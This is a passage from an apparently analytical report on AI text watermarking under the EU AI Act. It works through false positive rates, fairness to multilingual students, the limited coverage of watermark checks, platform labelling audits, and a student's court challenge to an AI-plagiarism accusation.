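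Neither Anthropic's explanation of how Claude's watermark works nor its help page on marking gives a false positive rate or a detection rate.

### Ten thousand passages

Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 5% of them carry an OpenAI watermark. Based on OpenAI's figures for psychology, the check flags 400 of the 500 marked passages and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 95 (1%) of the 9,500 unmarked passages. The predictive value is 400 out of 495, or about 81%, so nearly one flag in five is wrong.

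The check flagged those 95 students by chance. They have no writing habit in common, unlike the students whose plain English triggered a detector. If the university runs the check again on a different 200-token passage from each flagged student's essay, only about one of the 95 should be flagged again. About 320 of the 400 correctly flagged students would be flagged again, provided that their essays carry the watermark throughout. Repeating a detector on a second passage would help less, because the student's style is the same in both.

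The share of marked passages matters as much as it did for detectors. If only 1% of the 10,000 passages carry the watermark, the check makes 80 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and the predictive value falls to about 45%. Anthropic says its key can be used to answer "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?", but that likelihood also depends on what share of the submitted texts involve Claude, which an instructor rarely knows.

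The risk of a wrong flag also grows with each check. A student who hands in 40 assignments during a degree, all without AI, has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if each check has a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 4%, and at 0.01% it is about 0.4%. A rate of 1% may be tolerable for estimating how much of the internet is AI-generated, where errors in both directions can be corrected afterwards, but a check with that rate is a poor basis for accusing anyone. Srinivasan likewise says of AI detection in general that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education.

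### Checking for several providers' marks

A university that wants to cover all the popular chatbots has to run several providers' checks. Suppose it runs five on the same 10,000 passages. As before, 500 are marked, but each now carries one of the five providers' watermarks. Assume every check has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and that their errors are independent.

The chance that an unmarked passage gets through all five checks is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The other 4.9% of the 9,500 unmarked passages, about 466, receive at least one flag. There are still 400 correct flags, so the predictive value drops from 81% to about 46%. More than half of the flagged passages carry no watermark, although each check is as accurate as the one in the previous example.

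The errors might not be fully independent. A passage full of repeated phrases would be more likely to be wrongly flagged under every key, and careless preparation of the texts could cause errors in all five checks at once. If several checks tended to flag the same passages, fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but more of them would be flagged twice.

The reliability of a flag also depends on which provider's check produced it. If students hardly ever use one of the five chatbots, and only 20 of the 10,000 passages carry its watermark, its check correctly flags 16 passages and wrongly flags about 100, so a flag from that check has a predictive value of about 14%. An instructor might be especially suspicious of a student flagged for using an obscure chatbot, although such a flag is likely to be wrong because so few students use that chatbot.

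To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, the university would need a rate of about 0.2% for each check. A service that queries every provider could make this adjustment automatically, but an instructor who uses five separate websites would have to know about the problem and be able to change the thresholds. According to Rijo, OpenAI's tool reports only whether it finds a watermark, so the instructor could not apply a stricter threshold to its results.

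### What a stricter threshold costs

A provider can reduce wrong flags by requiring a closer match before it reports a watermark, but it will miss more marked text. OpenAI's detection rate of 80% at a 1% false positive rate allows a rough estimate of this trade-off, if scores follow a bell curve and vary about equally in marked and unmarked text. The table applies that estimate to the same 10,000 passages, 500 of them marked. Only the detection rate in the top row comes from OpenAI.

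| False positive rate of each check | Detection rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags, one check | Predictive value, one check | Wrong flags, five checks | Predictive value, five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 400 | 95 | 81% | 466 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 265 | 10 | 97% | 47 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 145 | 1 | 99% | 5 | 97% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents about 85 people from being wrongly flagged if each is checked once, and about 420 if each is checked five times, but the university misses 135 more marked passages. Universities usually consider it worse to punish an innocent student than to let a guilty one go, so by that standard the stricter threshold is clearly better. A provider that advertises its detection rate, however, has a reason to choose the looser one.

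The trade-off is much smaller for whole essays. A 1,500-word essay contains about 2,000 tokens, ten times as many as the passages in the table, so its average score should be about three times as high. If Astra, the OpenAI model that the company tested for loss of quality, wrote entire psychology essays with a watermark as strong as in OpenAI's tests, a check could use a false positive rate of one in a million and still catch nearly all of them. At that rate, running five checks or testing a student 40 times adds almost nothing to the risk of a false positive by chance.

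Editing makes a watermark harder to detect. Scaling up OpenAI's editing test in the same way suggests that a check with a false positive rate of one in a million would still catch about nine in ten 2,000-token essays with 10% of their words replaced. With 25% replaced, it would catch about three-quarters of such essays at a 1% false positive rate, half at 0.1%, and only about one in twenty at one in a million. These figures are extrapolated from short passages and assume that the watermark is equally strong throughout. But they show that the widely reported figure of 17%, which is for passages of about 300 words, understates what a check could find in longer work.

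The sensible threshold for a university therefore depends on the length of the text and the number of checks, which makes the Code's lack of a maximum error rate a problem. OpenAI reported its results at a false positive rate of 1% and Mistral at 0.1%, a tenfold difference in wrong flags. A single limit for all uses might not be wise, because a rate suitable for research would be far too high for a disciplinary case. But the Code could have required providers to state the false positive rate with every result, or to let the user choose one.

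Mistral's check comes closer to this because it returns a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as well. A tool that reports only "watermark found" at a 1% threshold would give an instructor the same answer for p-values of 0.008 and 0.0000008, although unmarked text would produce the second result 10,000 times less often. Mistral has also had a computer verify the mathematical guarantees behind its method, which rules out mistakes in the proofs but not in how someone prepares an essay for checking.

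Universities could test for the remaining sources of error themselves. Many have archives containing thousands of essays written before ChatGPT. These essays cannot contain any of these watermarks, so every flag would be a false positive. If a check flagged none of 30,000 old essays, its true false positive rate on that kind of work would very probably be below 0.01%. The test would reveal problems with repeated phrases, standard course wording and file formats that the theory leaves out, but it could not measure how often students will quote marked text in future. Providers promise educational institutions free and unlimited checks, so the test would mainly require staff time and care to protect former students' privacy.

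## Whether multilingual writers would again bear more of the burden

A check can be unfair to people writing in a second language in two ways. It can flag writers who used no AI, as the detectors of 2023 did, or writers who used AI only for help that their course allowed. If one group needs such help more than another, even a check that makes no technical errors will bring more of that group under suspicion. Watermarks largely prevent wrong flags on unaided writing but do little about flags on permitted help.

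Unaided writing matches a watermark only by chance, and the chance depends on the provider's key, not on how plain the English is. Shared phrases are a possible exception, because many learners memorise the same ones from textbooks. Such phrases might make up 60 words of a 1,500-word essay, and 70% of those words might happen to be "green" (favoured) under a provider's key. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the chance of a wrong flag would then rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 10,000. That is still far below the 61% of TOEFL essays that detectors flagged in 2023. The phrases could just as easily contain too few green words, which would make a wrong flag less likely.

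### Four students who used Claude

Flagging permitted help is harder to avoid. For example, four students might each submit a 1,500-word essay in English. The first wrote it in Spanish and had Claude translate it. The second wrote it in English and had Claude correct the grammar. The third had Claude rewrite half the paragraphs to make them more fluent, and the fourth had Claude write the whole essay.

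A watermark can exist only in words the model chooses. The table shows the estimated result for each student, using the green-list arithmetic and the same threshold of 4. The estimates use a green share of 70% when the model composes freely, and 60% when the student's own text already fixes the meaning and leaves fewer suitable wordings. These percentages are illustrative and were not measured from Claude.

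| What Claude did | Words Claude chose | Average score | Chance of a flag | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the essay | 1,500 | 7.7 | Almost certain | No |
| Corrected the grammar | About 60 | 0.3 | About 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Rewrote half the paragraphs | 750 | 3.9 | About 45% | Unclear |
| Wrote the essay | 1,500 | 15.5 | Almost certain | Yes |

A student who has Claude correct only their grammar has little to fear from its watermark. When Anthropic announced the watermark, the radio host Erick Erickson complained that articles he had only proofread with Claude would now carry a mark crediting Claude with the work. GeekWire, a technology news site, replies that minor fixes leave no room for a mark, because Claude has to reproduce the writer's words. akesha therefore overstates the case in writing that a student who has Claude fix a paragraph's grammar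 "produces marked text", although Anthropic's help page does list proofreading among the uses that can leave a mark. But a chatbot asked only to correct mistakes may also rephrase sentences, which could leave a mark, and a student who is unsure of their English is less likely to notice the changes.

Whether the check flags the student with the rewritten paragraphs depends on how much of the essay was rewritten and which parts the instructor submits. On the same assumptions, the check would flag about 5% of essays with three of ten paragraphs rewritten, but about 93% of those with seven. If the instructor submitted only the three rewritten paragraphs, the chance of a flag would rise from 5% to about 60%, because the student's own words would no longer dilute the signal.

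The check would flag both the translated essay and the generated one, and the score would not reliably tell them apart. The generated essay's score is twice as high in the table, but a generated essay full of names and fixed facts could also average 60% green and score 7.7. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, and OpenAI likewise warns on its help page about provenance signals that a mark in ChatGPT's text does not show whether the model was editing something the user had uploaded.

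How often a watermark is detected also depends on the language of the essay. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its check found the watermark in the resulting texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate ranged from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian. The company can strengthen the watermark in languages where it is weak, and did so in tests for those with detection rates below 60%.

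These differences depend on the language of the text, not the writer's first language. A student in Bucharest who writes without AI is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than one in Madrid, because the false positive rate is the same. But before any strengthening, if 5% of passages carry the watermark, about 78% of flags on Spanish passages are correct, compared with about 69% on Romanian ones.

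### Why text that is exempt from marking still carries a mark

EU law treats an AI-translated essay differently from an AI-generated one, but a watermark check does not. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's final guidelines exempt AI translations and standard editing. The Commission's test mainly considers what AI did to the content, whereas a watermark depends on whether AI produced the wording. Translation is the extreme case because it can replace every word while preserving the writer's meaning.

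Providers mark exempt text mainly because of where they apply the watermark. Anthropic builds it into the model, so it appears in all text from supported models, whichever product a person uses. To leave exempt text unmarked, a provider would have to separate requests for editing and translation from requests for new writing, and a single conversation can contain all three. Article 50(2) does not forbid providers from marking more text than it requires.

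Deliberately marking translations would also make watermarks harder to evade. Someone could have one model write an essay in Spanish and another translate it into English. The translation would destroy any watermark in the Spanish, so unless the second model added its own, the English essay would have none.

The exemption can still produce different results for students who had the same help. OpenAI leaves watermarking off by default for companies that build on its models through its API, though they can turn it on for a project or the whole organisation. A translation app built this way may therefore produce unmarked translations. If one student uses that app and another uses Claude, only the second student submits watermarked text.

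A student's translation may carry a mark solely because the provider found it simpler or safer to mark everything. An instructor who knows only that EU law requires companies to mark AI-generated content could easily conclude that the law required this mark too. The exemption does not protect the student, because it limits only what the provider must do, and the university can still forbid translation software.

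### Who uses AI for language help

Whether this burden falls mainly on multilingual students depends on who uses AI to translate or reword their work. HEPI cites research by Arslan and colleagues, who found that international students in the UK use AI mainly to overcome language barriers, cope with unfamiliar academic conventions and meet their courses' writing standards. International students make up 24% of students in UK higher education and 51% of postgraduates.

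"International" is only a rough substitute for "multilingual", since it includes an American in Edinburgh and leaves out a British student who grew up speaking Urdu. We also can't tell from students' reasons for using AI how many have it translate whole essays and how many ask it to explain a word. The evidence for disabled students is thinner. It is plausible, as akesha expects, that they will be over-represented among marked submissions, since a dyslexic student may have permission to use AI to restructure sentences, but akesha offers no figures.

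A made-up example shows how much a difference in permitted use could matter. Suppose a course allows AI for language help but not for writing the essay, and the university has a perfect watermark check:

| | Multilingual students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the course | 300 | 700 |
| Had AI translate or reword their own essay | 90 (30%) | 35 (5%) |
| Had AI write the essay | 15 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
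| Flags | 105 | 70 |
| Share of flags on students who broke the rules | 14% | 50% |

The two groups cheat at the same rate, and every flag correctly identifies a watermark. Yet among students who obeyed the rules, the check flags 32% of the multilingual students (90 of 285) and only 5% of the others (35 of 665). A flag is also much weaker evidence of misconduct against a multilingual student. About half of the flagged students in the other group had cheated, and an instructor who assumed the same of flagged multilingual students would greatly overestimate how many of them had.

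Telling instructors about this difference would not fully solve the problem. If they then gave multilingual students the benefit of the doubt, they would be judging students by language background, and multilingual students who had cheated could more easily get away with it. It would be fairer to ask every flagged student for the same further evidence. But investigations take time and cause worry even when they clear the student, and in this example 90 of the 125 students investigated despite breaking no rule would be multilingual.

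In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie calls such patterns "digital accents". The project, which the University of Pennsylvania's Mack Institute lists as a funded research proposal, uses 1,500 TOEFL essays and three levels of AI help. Xie concludes that watermark checks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI to learn English and improve their writing. Xie counts flags on legitimate help as false positives, but a provider would count them as correct because the watermark is there. A provider could therefore report a very low false positive rate while a university saw many flags it would consider false.

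Xie proposes to reduce these flags with conformal outlier detection, a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of reference cases. A university could collect essays that students had written with permitted help and flag a new essay only if its watermark score was unusually high compared with theirs. If 4 of 999 reference essays scored at least as high as the new one, its p-value would be (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. An essay from the same population as the reference set would get a p-value that low at most 0.5% of the time.

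This method tests whether an essay shows more AI involvement than permitted help usually leaves, rather than whether AI was involved at all. It could work well where a course allows light rewording, but the choice of reference essays is critical. If they came mostly from fluent writers who needed little help, a second-language writer's permitted rewording would look extreme. Where a course allows translation, the method cannot distinguish translated essays from generated ones, because a representative reference set would contain many essays in which AI chose every word.

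Watermarks give students more control than detectors did. A learner whose plain English triggered a detector could avoid a flag only by writing differently, whereas anyone who writes without AI is almost certain to pass a watermark check. A student could also choose a translation tool that leaves no mark. But while a fluent writer can easily go without AI, a less fluent one could be left unable to express an argument they understand perfectly well. Students who know which tools leave marks would also have an advantage unrelated to honesty.

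### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI raised this problem two years before it began marking ChatGPT's text. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), in an update of 4 August 2024, confirmed that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was still considering alternatives. The company's research suggested that watermarking could affect some groups more than others and might "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool for non-native English speakers". SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that some employees shared this concern, arguing that people less proficient in English commonly use AI to reach native-speaking audiences.

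OpenAI described its watermark as highly accurate, so the stigma it feared would come from readers correctly learning that a writer had used AI. Reducing the error rate would not remove that risk, and detecting more AI use would increase it.

OpenAI had other reasons to wait. According to its update, a user could defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting it. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across large volumes of text. The company was also exploring signed metadata for text, which it said would have no false positives.

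Commercial interests may have mattered as well. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a repost of a 2024 article from The Verge, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one in a survey OpenAI commissioned, but almost 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed separately said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. Concern for second-language writers therefore suited OpenAI's commercial interests, though it could still be sincere and correct.

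By October 2026, EU law no longer allowed OpenAI to delay watermarking ChatGPT's text. OpenAI watermarks the text only in the EU and restricts who can check for the watermark. The check is open to institutions that study subjects such as provenance and the reliability of detection, and OpenAI says other uses are currently outside the programme. A university's research group could apply, but an office that investigates misconduct apparently could not. The help page does not mention second-language writers, but its warning that a watermark does not show how much a person contributed is directly relevant to them.

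For now, these limits protect students better than any change to the watermark could. When ChatGPT translates a text, it still generates the words of the translation, so the reason for the concern in 2024 remains. If OpenAI later opened its check to misconduct offices, students would lose this protection even if the technology stayed the same.

Claude's users have less protection of this sort. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region, and the private preview of its watermark check is open to educational organisations. A student in Toronto who has Claude translate an essay will thus submit text marked because of a European law, even though that law does not require marks on translations.

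### When students may use the help and declare it

Supporters of marking have a good reply to much of this. If a course allows translation and the student declares it, the instructor learns nothing new from a positive result, which even supports the student's account. On this view, any harm comes from unclear rules or from students who hide what they did, and the remedy is to make honest declarations normal. akesha gives the example of a student who writes that Claude translated an outline and that the student then wrote the English text, a statement more useful to a teacher than a watermark result.

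The reply depends on universities recognising permitted help when students describe it, but in two cases being open about language help did not protect the student. HEPI reports that a student at an English university, who was writing in a second language, told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The higher education ombudsman for England and Wales later upheld part of the student's complaint. In the other case, an international student believed that the rules permitted Grammarly as language support, and the university dismissed this without explanation. The ombudsman upheld that complaint in full.

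A declaration can also lower a student's mark, even when the rules allow the help, because an examiner may think less of an essay if AI improved its English. Even if the penalty were the same for everyone, it would affect multilingual students more as a group because more of them would declare language help. In the made-up course above, deducting 2 marks out of 100 for every declared use of language help would lower the average among multilingual students by 0.6 marks and among the others by 0.1. The gap would widen if examiners who already doubted a student's English gave the AI more of the credit for the ideas. A university could reduce the risk by withholding declarations from examiners until they had graded the work, though this would not suit courses that assess the quality of the English.

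Some students may therefore stay silent even when they have done nothing wrong. In a comment on the HEPI article, an employee of Studiosity, which offers universities writing support as an alternative to detection, cites the company's 2026 survey with the polling firm YouGov. Of the students who used AI, 75% were stressed about false accusations from detectors, and the figure for international students was 81%. The gap is modest, and the survey measured worry about detectors, not watermarks. But students who expect not to be believed have less reason to declare their AI use, and a watermark later found in their work would look like proof of dishonesty. A disabled student who fully explains why they needed AI may also have to disclose their disability to someone who would not otherwise have known.

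A watermark also remains in the translated essay if the student later uses it as a writing sample for a job or another degree, while a declaration stays with the course. A reader who can check for the watermark could find it without knowing that the course had allowed translation.

Even inside the course, declaring a translation does not prove that the student wrote the original, because a student whose essay Claude had generated could make the same claim. The obvious evidence is the draft in the student's first language. If Claude had written the Spanish draft too, it might carry its own watermark, so an instructor could check both versions. A watermark in the draft would cast doubt on the student's account, while its absence would fit that account but could also mean that the student had used a different model. Either way, the instructor would need someone who reads Spanish, and the student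 would need to have kept a draft that a classmate writing in English would not have to produce.

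## What the absence of a mark or label shows

Most essays that a university checks for watermarks will test negative. The strength of a negative result as evidence that an essay was not AI-generated depends on how much AI-generated text carries a watermark and whether the university has the tools to detect those watermarks.

### Which text carried a mark at the end of 2026

The marking duty has covered older AI systems since 2 December, when the transition period ended. In August, as UNU noted, Anthropic's watermark covered only new Claude models. Anthropic's help page now lists 19 models whose text carries it, including several released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a programmer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words. The company marks text worldwide, including text from Claude models on Amazon's, Google's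 and Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI's coverage is narrower. In October the company announced that it would start watermarking output from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex over the following weeks, for eligible users in the EU. Rijo reports that OpenAI did not name the models or explain what makes a piece of text eligible. Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but only for some models.

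Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a user asked whether text from the API is watermarked too. A staff member answered that it isn't, then posted a correction saying that it is. A later reply added that Google offers no public tool for checking text from the Gemini models it hosts and does not publish the date when watermarking began for each model. Most instructors therefore have no way to check for Google's text watermark, even though Google has signed the Code.

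Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to cover, because anyone who runs one on their own computer also controls the software that would add the watermark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists local use of open-source tools among the situations in which provenance schemes fail. Even a user who wants to comply and uses Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text may leave a mark that nobody else can find, because each user manages their own keys.

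| Source of the text | When it carries a watermark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Worldwide, for supported models | Approved organisations, including educational ones |
| ChatGPT and Codex | For eligible users in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Other companies' products built on OpenAI models | If the company has turned it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
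| Gemini | In the app, on the website and through the programming interface | No public tool for text |
| A model on the user's own computer | If the user adds one | Someone with that user's key |

Coverage may improve as enforcement begins. The EU is still drafting common standards for marking and detection, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up.

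### Why "no mark" does not mean "human-written"

A text without a detectable mark may come from a person, from a model that doesn't mark its output, or from a model that does, if someone later reworded the text. It may also be too short for a mark to be detected, or carry a mark that the instructor's tool cannot read. The absence of signed metadata is also inconclusive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent".

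UNU concludes that absence "rules almost nothing out", and it is right that a missing mark doesn't prove a person wrote the text. A negative result can still make AI authorship less likely, by an amount that depends on how much AI text carries a mark the university can check. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays. Half of the 200 came from a model whose watermark the university can check, and the check finds it in 80% of those. The university flags 80 AI essays and misses 120. If false positives are rare enough to ignore, 920 essays remain unflagged and AI wrote 120 of them, so a negative result lowers the chance that AI wrote a given essay from 20% to about 13%.

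If AI wrote a share *p* of all texts, and a share *m* of those AI texts have no detectable mark, then the chance that AI wrote a given unmarked text is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| AI texts with no detectable mark | If AI wrote 20% of all texts | If AI wrote 50% of all texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 60% | 13% | 38% |
| 90% | 18% | 47% |

If checks covered nearly all AI text, a negative result would be useful evidence that a person wrote the text, but universities are far from having that coverage. For example, a university might have access only to Anthropic's check. If Claude wrote a fifth of its students' AI essays and the check caught 90% of those, it would miss 82% of the AI essays. If AI wrote 20% of all essays, a negative result would lower the chance that AI wrote a particular essay only from 20% to 17%. For a student under suspicion, if other evidence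 had put the chance of AI use at 80%, a negative result would lower it only to about 77%.

A missing label on a published article is even weaker evidence that a person wrote it, because the labelling duty exempts a lot of AI-written text, including anything an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many social media users. Readers could not conclude that a person had written an unlabelled article even if everyone obeyed the law.

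### Audits of images and video

A mark also does little for readers if nobody tells them about it. Nine social media platforms say they look for signals embedded in AI-generated files and use them to add labels, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Researchers and journalists have tested such claims by uploading AI-generated images and videos and checking whether a label appeared.

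The news site Indicator published 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for its first audit, in October 2025. It repeated the audit in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and waited 24 hours after uploading them.

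| Audit | Sample | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads | 61% overall, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

The trend is upward, but some of the apparent improvement may come from differences in the files and platforms the audits used. In September, 15 of the 17 files carried signals that the researchers could detect with free tools, so most of the failures were not due to missing marks. Platforms can also be inconsistent. YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

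The researchers also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals had disappeared, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still find. Similarly, in a Washington Post test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept a video's Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

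Test uploads show how platforms treat content whose maker has not tried to hide its origin. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 by hand. They found most of these by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Among the posts from those searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. The annotators also counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

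None of these audits included text, and their rates should not be applied to essays. The most common technical failure, the loss of signed metadata during upload, matters less for a chatbot's reply, which usually has no metadata to lose. However, a platform can automatically check every upload and show the result to millions of people, whereas a paragraph pasted into an email or essay gets no such check. Text does share the problem of coordination, because in both media a mark helps only if the person or company receiving the content looks for that provider's mark and can read it.

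### Whether people trust unlabelled content more

Partial labelling could do harm if people take a missing label as a sign that something is genuine. Psychologists have found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more credible, which is known as the *implied truth effect*. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this research and reports that the effect remains even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Written guidance from universities may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

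Unlike a credibility warning, an AI label describes how content was made without calling it false, but readers do not fully separate the two ideas. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people judged text less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether the text argued for one side or presented both. The paper warns that readers may assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust it too much, even when it is inaccurate, though its own experiment found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that was unlabelled.

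Labels can also mislead people about accurate content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. It also points out that an earlier experiment on image labels used only misleading AI-generated images. That experiment could not show whether labelling makes people more likely to believe a false story illustrated with a real photograph, which would correctly carry no label.

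Other evidence points to the opposite risk, that people will distrust everything. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed participants human-written Airbnb profiles and described some as written by AI. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the *Replicant Effect*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies the idea to Amazon, where nobody can easily verify who wrote a book and people can suspect any title.

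Both reactions are possible because readers differ in how complete they believe labelling is. Those who think it is nearly complete have some reason to trust unlabelled content, while those who know it is patchy may suspect everything. An instructor could react either way to a negative watermark result. The experiments do not show which reaction is more likely, because they dealt with news, images and online profiles, and text watermarks are invisible to anyone who doesn't run a check.

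### Students who escape the check

Suppose four students at a university in Paris break the rules by each submitting an unedited AI-written essay. One uses Claude, one ChatGPT, one Gemini and one a model running on a laptop. If the university has joined Anthropic's preview, it can identify the Claude essay. The ChatGPT essay may also carry a watermark, but OpenAI does not currently give misconduct offices access to its detector. No public tool can find the watermark in the Gemini essay, and the laptop essay probably doesn't have one. Only the student who used Claude is likely to be penalised on the basis of a watermark, although none of the four tried to hide their AI use.

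Students who learn how this works can choose a tool that doesn't mark its text. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users suggests that some would, although people who say they would switch may not do so, and switching becomes harder as more companies mark their text. But even a modest shift would make a negative result less informative. In the example of 1,000 essays, the university could detect a watermark in 80 of the 200 AI essays. If the students who submitted 20 of those 80 switched to an unmarked tool, the university would detect only 60, and the share of unflagged essays written by AI would rise from 13% to 15%.

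AI-text detectors have a similar weakness, but it depends less on which model a student used. Suppose AI wrote 20% of essays, nobody altered them, and a detector caught 99.6% of the AI ones, as Pangram did in its developers' tests on unfamiliar models. An essay that the detector didn't flag would then have about a 0.1% chance of being written by AI. But if every AI essay had gone through disguising software, and the detector caught only 4% of them, that chance would be about 19%, close to the original 20%.

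For an unaltered essay, a negative result from a good detector is therefore better evidence that AI didn't write it than a missing watermark is, at least while universities can check for so few providers' marks. Neither is much evidence when a student has worked to avoid being caught. If a university clears every student whose essay passes the check, those who evaded it keep grades for work that AI did. Where the university ranks students or limits top grades, classmates who followed the rules are also worse off. Meanwhile, a student who openly had Claude translate an essay may have to explain a positive result.

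### Why partial coverage may still be worthwhile

Supporters of marking can accept all of this and still defend the law, which, as UNU notes, was written with the limits of watermarks in mind. Much AI-generated text online comes from people who want a lot of text cheaply and have little reason to reword each item. If providers mark text by default, much of this text will carry a mark unless someone tries to avoid it.

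Watermarks are also easier to detect in bulk output. A website could test four 50-word reviews from one account together. If they all carried the same provider's watermark, the chance of detecting it in the earlier green-list example would rise from 8% to 96%, with no increase in the false positive rate. A person could usually post one fake review undetected but would find it much harder to post hundreds.

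Marks can also help researchers estimate how much text comes from AI without judging any particular writer. Suppose 6% of the reviews on a website carry a detectable watermark, after correcting for false positives. AI was then involved in at least about 6% of the reviews. If researchers also know that 40% of AI-generated reviews carry a detectable mark, they can estimate the total at 15%. The 15% estimate is much less certain than the 6% minimum, because it depends on how many people use unmarked models.

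Rijsbosch and colleagues make a comparable case for labels on images and video. Platforms miss many posts but already label a substantial number, which helps them manage low-quality AI content and inform viewers. About 9% of the posts the researchers found by searching for sensitive subjects carried an AI label.

The weakness of this defence is that the content most likely to escape labelling may also do the most harm. Deepfakes that the researchers found through searches on sensitive subjects were less likely to carry a label than those found through terms such as "madewithai". This may be because people who openly mention AI are less likely to remove the signals from their files. Deepfakes in the full hand-checked sample had a median of 160,000 views, so even a few missed ones could reach a large audience.

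The overall effect of labelling only some deepfakes depends on how viewers react to the unlabelled ones. Suppose a label makes people 30 percentage points less likely to believe a deepfake. Labelling 14 of 43 equally popular deepfakes would then reduce belief overall unless it raised belief in each of the other 29 by more than about 14 points. An implied truth effect that large would be surprising, but a smaller one would still cancel part of the benefit.

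The argument from bulk output is much weaker for student essays, because a university has to judge each student separately. It could still use watermark checks to estimate how many of a course's essays involved AI, without opening a case against anyone. If many essays carried a mark, the instructor might change the assignment or clarify the rules. If few did, the instructor would need to know which tools were used before concluding that the students had written the essays themselves.

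## How a person can challenge a wrong finding

Most documented disputes over AI accusations concern detectors, because universities have had access to watermark checks for only a few months. Students who won these disputes often did so because the university had ignored their evidence, broken its own rules or dismissed an explanation without giving reasons. They seldom won by proving that the software was wrong.

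### Newby v. Adelphi University

The fullest public record comes from New York. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero. When they met, the professor asked about Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar or generate whole passages. The professor reported that Newby said he had used Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay. In his petition, Newby stated that he had denied using Grammarly to write it. Both accounts could be true if he used Grammarly only for corrections.

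Newby objected in writing and submitted results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote the essay. On 3 December, Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified him that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose access to course registration. The next day the professor wrote to Newby with some surprise. He had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused the appeal two days later.

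Orion Newby's family hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In January 2026 the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, decided *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) in his favour. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and does not rehear the case.

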